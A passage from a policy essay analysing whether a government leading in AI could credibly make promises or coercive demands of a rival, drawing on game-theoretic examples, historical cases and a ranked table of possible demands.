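Even a gesture of goodwill that required a large sacrifice would not show a rival whether the government leading in AI was restrained or aggressive. Such sacrifices often prove sincerity because an insincere government would refuse to make them. Here, though, an aggressive government would make the sacrifice too, because it has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack before its AI is ready.

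A penalty for breaking the promise works better in principle. In Patell and Guest's basic model, the penalty has to be at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by dominating its rival. They doubt that damage to America's reputation would be large enough. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

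Two problems make any such penalty less reliable. One, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that the promise has to hold after AI has made the leader far stronger and richer, when today's penalties may look trivial. Suppose the leader would gain 100 by breaking its promise, and puts up a bond of 100 that it would forfeit if it did. If AI then makes the gain ten times larger, the bond covers only a tenth of it.

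The type-shift problem is that the leader's intentions may change. Officials leave office, and those who stay may want more once they can easily take it. Suppose a rival is 90 percent sure that the present American government is restrained, and thinks each new government has a 10 percent chance of being aggressive. After five changes of government, it would see only about a 53 percent chance that all six governments had been restrained. Knowing more about the present government's intentions would do little to solve this problem, though a larger bond could help with the power-shift problem.

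Patell and Guest consider several ways of making the promise harder to break:

- The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its word, although a very powerful United States might take them back by force.
- It could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks, or that switch themselves off over another country's territory. Each side would worry that the other could fool a weapon about whether an attack had begun. A weapon that only has to know where it is would be harder to fool.
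- It could arrange for some of its own military data centres to lose power automatically if it struck first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a loosely similar provision, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

These measures would require a great power to give up some control over its forces, and Patell and Guest admit that Washington is very unlikely to agree to them now. Congress could more easily tighten its control over the use of force. But past proposals have covered operations that involve American troops and last more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might not involve troops or last that long.

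A rival would also have to verify that the AI systems it had seen could not or would not help to overpower it, and that no others existed. Verifying the second is harder because it could require tracking most large computers in the United States. Even a harmless AI system could help design a better weapon or a more dangerous successor.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure what the leader can do, because the leader then has less fear to remove. Suppose a preventive war would do the rival 200 units of harm and being trampled would do it 1,000. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 20 percent. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can produce a decisive advantage, a 60 percent chance that America would get one, and a 50 percent chance that America would then use it, the overall chance is 15 percent and the rival waits. If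 new breakthroughs raise the first two estimates to 90 and 80 percent, the overall chance rises to 36 percent. To prevent an attack, America would have to lower the third from 50 to below 28 percent.

That seems achievable, but the United States would be attempting it without making any demands. A leader that also threatened its rival would give the rival reasons to raise that estimate. Washington faced this assurance dilemma with North Korea.

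### Will the lead shrink or grow?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival would lose 10 by meeting an AI leader's demand. If it stalls, it loses 3 in trade and has an even chance of holding out until the lead disappears. If the lead lasts, it has to yield after all and loses the 10 as well. Its expected loss from stalling is therefore 3 + 5 = 8, which is less than 10, so it stalls. It will stall whenever it thinks its chance of outlasting the lead is better than 30 percent.

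A growing lead changes the rival's calculation. Suppose that a rival that stalls loses 3 now and 20 more when it later faces a larger demand, 23 in total. If yielding now settles the matter, the rival loses only 10. But if the leader will make the larger demand anyway, a rival that yields loses 30 and would do better to stall. It will therefore yield only if it thinks the chance of facing the larger demand after it yields is below 65 percent.

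The rival may also have a third choice, sabotaging the leader's data centres. If that stopped the lead from growing and brought a loss of 15 from retaliation, it would be better for the rival than stalling, with a loss of 23, or yielding, with a loss of 30. Yielding becomes the rival's best choice only if the leader makes a believable promise, which brings the loss from yielding close to 10. A leader therefore has more leverage when its advantage is growing than when it is fading, but it also has a greater need for the rival to trust it.

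This makes Aschenbrenner's deal hard to time. China has good reason to stall until it is clear that the United States will win, and after that it has more to fear from whatever Washington might ask for next. There may be a time in between when a deal would work, but both governments would have to recognise it, and China would have to rely on an American promise for its survival.

At present, a rival could reasonably hope to outlast the American lead. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says that Chinese AI is close behind the frontier. It blames distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one, and gaps in export controls. If the United States and its allies act on both, Anthropic thinks they may secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter export controls, so its estimate is hardly independent. But even 24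 months is only two thirds of the three years in Amodei's comparison with the swordsmen.

A lead of a given length matters more when AI is improving faster. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building its own successors. If Chinese leaders believe him, they should worry less about how many months behind they are and more about whether the gap is about to widen.

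The leader would still have to turn better models into better military forces. The United States took four years to turn its atomic monopoly into 170 bombs. AI might greatly shorten this process, but a rival that sees a lead of a year or two may well expect that lead to be gone before the leader has built weapons that would make its threats frightening.

A deliberate slowdown would also affect the timing. If only the leader slowed down, its rival would have a strong reason to stall while catching up. According to The Straits Times, Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. President Trump rejected a slowdown on 14 September, saying "whoever wins AI wins."

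### Acting without asking

An AI leader can avoid some of these difficulties by doing what it wants without making a demand. It might train a far more capable model in secret and reveal it only when it was ready. The rival would then have to accept the new situation or escalate, the choice India faced at Kargil. India could retake the heights, but the rival could not undo a finished model by bombing the data centre that trained it, because the leader would have copies elsewhere.

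That gives the rival a strong reason to act before the model is finished, if it finds out in time. Hendrycks and colleagues note that satellites could easily observe a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A training run spread among commercial data centres might escape notice, but the rival would have reason to suspect all of them. If it discovered the secret later, it would find any American promise about AI much harder to believe, because Washington had hidden one project and might be hiding others.

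New missile defences are poorly suited to a fait accompli because they take too long to build. Pakistan occupied empty posts in a single winter, but a leader that wanted thousands of interceptors in orbit would have to launch them in full view over months or years, while the rival watched its ability to retaliate shrink. The leader would have made no demand for the rival to refuse, so the rival would have to escalate to stop the deployment, but its first step could be fairly small. It could shoot down a few unmanned interceptors without killing anyone, and the leader would then have to decide whether to go to war over them. Hendrycks and colleagues see a precedent for restraint in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow limited their defences to keep both sides vulnerable.

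The leader could also sabotage its rival's AI project. This would not require the rival to consent or to believe a promise from the leader. But the leader would have to repeat the attack whenever the rival rebuilt, and the rival could retaliate against the leader's data centres. A country whose economy and armed forces depend more on AI has more to lose from such an exchange, even if it is better at hacking.

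A leader can therefore gain a good deal without its rival's agreement, but only by improving its own position or damaging the rival's. It needs that agreement to get inspectors into the rival's laboratories or to set up a working hotline.

### From a hotline to a change of government

The table ranks six demands from safest to most dangerous, assuming that the rival's arsenal survives. The ranking is an inference from the nine cases and the proposals above. No study has tested it, and a reader could reasonably swap neighbouring rows.

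| Demand | What the rival would lose | Clarity | Time to comply | Verification | Saving face | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Almost nothing | High | Weeks | Easy, except for honesty | Easy, since both join | Hardly needed |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Little, unless it fears a surprise attack | Fair | Days to promise, longer to carry out | Very hard | Easy, since both promise | Some |
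| Inspected limits on computing power | Some secrecy and progress | Fair | Months | Possible for large known sites | Possible if both accept limits | A good deal |
| A halt to frontier AI | Its chance of catching up | Low | Immediate, then indefinite | Very hard | Hard unless both halt | Very hard to give |
| Surrender of missile submarines | Much of its ability to retaliate | High | Months or years | Fairly easy | Almost impossible | Nearly impossible to give |
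| A change of government | Its leaders' power and perhaps their lives | Low | No workable deadline | Easy at first, hard later | Impossible | Of little use to those removed |

Governments can agree on a channel for AI incidents without threats, as Washington and Beijing did in September 2026. Threatening a rival into joining would probably do harm, because the rival would seem to be giving in over something it might have wanted anyway. The leader could check whether the rival answered calls on the channel, but it could not force the rival to admit to an embarrassing accident. The rival might do that only if it expected not to be punished for its honesty.

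Asking a rival to keep humans in control of nuclear launch is also a small demand, but an outsider can hardly check the software inside another country's nuclear command system, so the AI leader would have to rely on the rival's own interest in keeping the promise. That interest could weaken if the rival feared that a surprise attack would kill its top officials, because a system that retaliates without them would then look more attractive, as Dead Hand did to Moscow. An AI leader that used AI to hunt for the rival's missiles would therefore make its own demand harder for the rival to accept.

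Inspected limits on computing power would require the rival to give up much more. Inspectors could check these limits by counting chips, which is an advantage because nobody can measure how much closer a laboratory is to superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a project and confirm that it follows the rules without revealing its secrets. The methods are still new, and limits would do little about undeclared data centres. The rival would also worry about what else inspectors might learn, since a list of its data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage them.

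The leader could make such limits easier to accept by observing them too. The rival would benefit from the leader's slower progress and could tell its public that both countries had agreed to the same rules. Trade would be a reasonable way to apply pressure, because the leader could withhold chips or medicines without threatening the rival's survival and restore them when the rival complied. An agreement on these terms is probably the most an AI leader could hope to get by coercion. The rival could still delay for months by disputing definitions, such as what counts as a chip, while it tried to catch up.

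A demand to halt frontier AI altogether would be much harder to press. The frontier moves, so a model forbidden today may soon be ordinary. If only the rival halted, the leader would pull further ahead, and each month of compliance would leave the rival less able to resist the next demand. The Baruch Plan had the same drawback for Stalin. A halt by both sides would be much less threatening, and closer in difficulty to the limits on computing power, but it would still need better verification than anyone has now.

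The leader could clearly state a demand that a rival give up its missile submarines and check whether it had complied, because the submarines are large, few and easy to count in port. This would not help the leader force the rival to comply, because the submarines are among the weapons that let it refuse. Britain would lose its whole nuclear force by complying, while China would still have missiles on trucks and in silos. But China could expect the leader to demand the missiles on trucks next, and it would have good reason to disperse its missiles or prepare to launch them at the first warning.

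Demanding a change of government is worse still, because the rulers who would have to comply would lose everything. The AI leader could offer something to their country but hardly anything to them. A promise of safe exile would depend on the AI leader's goodwill for the rest of their lives, and they would control nuclear weapons until they left. It is also unclear what would satisfy the demand, since the AI leader might dislike their successors just as much.

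The danger of a demand depends partly on what the leader would do after a refusal. If a rival turned down an incident channel, the leader could try again next year, but if it refused to give up its submarines, the leader would have to back down in public or start hunting for them. The leader should therefore ask, before making a demand, whether it would want to carry out the threat behind it.

### If the lead were overwhelming

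Some people expect that a large enough lead would remove these limits. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", with robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Amadori and colleagues call this kind of view the dominance doctrine. It holds that the leader could disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and stop their AI programmes by threats or force. The lower half of the table would then matter little, because a rival that refused to surrender its submarines would lose them anyway.

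Japan's surrender in August 1945 gives some support to this view. After two atomic bombs and a Soviet declaration of war, Japan accepted an occupation that remade its government. A state that cannot strike back and expects to be destroyed may give up almost anything. But Japan had already lost most of its navy and many of its cities, and its leaders still held out for the emperor's position, which the Americans let him keep in a reduced form. That same year, the Soviet Union, which also had no nuclear weapons but had a powerful army, refused to give way over Romania.

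Hendrycks and colleagues separate two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its rivals in most conflicts while nuclear deterrence still held, and one with a "strategic monopoly" could overcome their nuclear forces as well. Subnuclear dominance might let a leader press harder over trade or limits on computing power, but only a strategic monopoly would make it much safer to demand that a rival give up its submarines or change its government. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that AI can provide such a monopoly, since the leader would need a set of difficult technologies to work at the same time.

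The dominance doctrine is hard to rule out because it concerns weapons that nobody has built. If its supporters are right about those weapons, the leader would no longer need to worry much about its rival's stakes or pride. But the leader could not test a disarming strike in advance, and its rival would be judging the same technology from outside. The leader might believe it could destroy every missile while the rival believed many would survive. The leader would then feel safe demanding the rival's submarines, even though the rival would feel safe refusing.

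Before gaining such an advantage, a leader would also go through a period when it could not yet disarm its rival but the rival expected that it soon would. The rival would still have its weapons but fewer and fewer chances to use them. Aschenbrenner seems to see this danger too, since he wants to offer China a deal before it resorts to a last-ditch attack. An overwhelming lead might eventually make large demands safe, but making them too early could start a war.
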